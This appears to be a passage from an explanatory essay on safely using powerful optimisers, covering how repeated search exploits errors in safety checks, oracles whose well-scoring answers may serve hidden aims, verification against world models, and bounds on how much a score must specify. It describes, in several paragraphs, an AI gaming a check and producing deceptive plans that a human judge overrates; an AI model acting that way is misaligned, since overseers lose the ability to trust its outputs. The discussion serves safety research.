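Repeated searching can also defeat a check. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes 1% of bad proposals. If the program submits a new bad proposal each time one fails, it has a 95% chance of getting one through within 300 attempts. The check has then become part of the score, and the search exploits the check's errors too. People can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by keeping a second test that they don't use to guide the search.

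Checking is also harder if the optimiser may have aims of its own. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer considers a powerful oracle (a system that only answers questions) whose answers always score well but may also serve some other purpose. Measuring the score again will not expose that purpose, so he wants to get good enough answers without letting the oracle choose freely among them. This problem differs from the curse, in which random errors make a proposal worse than it looks. An untrustworthy oracle's answer can be exactly as good as it looks on the test and still be harmful in another way.

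### Verifying plans against a model of the world

Testing is not an option if one bad plan would be a disaster. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes requiring a quantitative safety guarantee instead. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what counts as safe, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

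Suppose a program controls the valves of a reservoir, and the specification is that the water never rises above 10 metres. In the world model, between 0 and 2 cubic metres of water flow in each second. The verifier proves that the program meets this specification for every pattern of inflow in that range. An optimiser can then search for the most profitable way to run the reservoir. No plan that passes verification can raise the water above 10 metres in the world model, because the proof, unlike a test, covers every case the search could reach.

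The guarantee depends on the world model. If a storm brings in 3 cubic metres a second, the proof does not apply. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every effect that matters for the specification and the use, though it need not describe anything else. Where feasible, they also want it to be cautious, for example by allowing for 5 cubic metres a second. The operator may then have to keep the reservoir half empty.

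The main doubt is whether anyone can build an adequate world model outside narrow engineering tasks. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. An optimiser makes this worse if profitable plans tend to be those whose dangers the world model leaves out, because a search for profit will then favour them. Castle Bravo's designers left out one reaction even though no optimiser was searching for plans that exploited the gap. A proof also gives the risk only on the assumption that the world model is right, so a risk estimate must also include the chance that the model is flawed, as Ord and colleagues argue for collider safety.

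*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case once the cases become complex enough, however much computing power is available. A verifier that rejects some safe plans can still be useful if it never passes an unsafe one and passes enough good ones. But the result suggests that the most complicated plans will be the hardest to certify, and those may be the ones people most want from a powerful optimiser.

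### When partial understanding is enough

How much would people need to specify before a very powerful search was safe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, a fraction s of outcomes is safe, and the optimiser can bring about any given outcome with probability a. For the optimiser to have at least an even chance of producing a safe outcome, the score it maximises must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

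(1/2a) × log₂(1/(4s(1 − s)))

The 1/a appears because the designers do not know which outcomes will be possible, so the score has to be right about many of them. If one outcome in 100 is safe and any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice, suggesting that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the score would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

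Their theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This resembles the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem, and it rules out the regularities that make extrapolation possible. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the minimum would often remain just as large. Whether it does depends on how well human preferences generalise, which they cannot determine mathematically. Another of their proofs shows that even a score with very little information can improve on doing nothing if the search is weak enough. Partial understanding can therefore be enough for a limited search, even if it would not be enough for an unlimited one.

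Some alignment researchers think that useful tasks will require unlimited optimisation. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a dialogue about asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. One speaker argues that the hard part is finding a plan that works and isn't hostile to human values, because a difficult task needs a powerful plan and nobody knows how to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes deadly ones. The other worries that training the oracle to give only plans that seem reasonable might produce deceptive ones. The human judge would then be the predictor, and the search would find plans that the judge overrates.

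People may not have to trust a powerful optimiser all at once. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Paul Christiano considers a pure optimiser that finds high-scoring inputs for any objective, and thinks ordinary training may well be easier to make safe than such an optimiser. Training changes a network in small steps, so each version can help people supervise the next, and each step goes only slightly beyond what people have already checked. But errors can accumulate. If each step independently had a 99% chance of preserving what matters, 100 steps together would have only a 37% chance.

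Knowledge of the mechanism could also help to check why an option scores well. The Alignment Research Center hopes to build a tool that detects whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". The tool would need an account of how good options usually get their scores, but not a full account of the model, and it would reject options that score well in some other way. In the spring example, it would reject the load of 10, because 1,512 of the predicted 1,522 comes from the part that nobody has explained. It would also reject a good proposal that scored well for a new but sound reason. No one has yet built such a tool that works reliably on a large network under a strong search.
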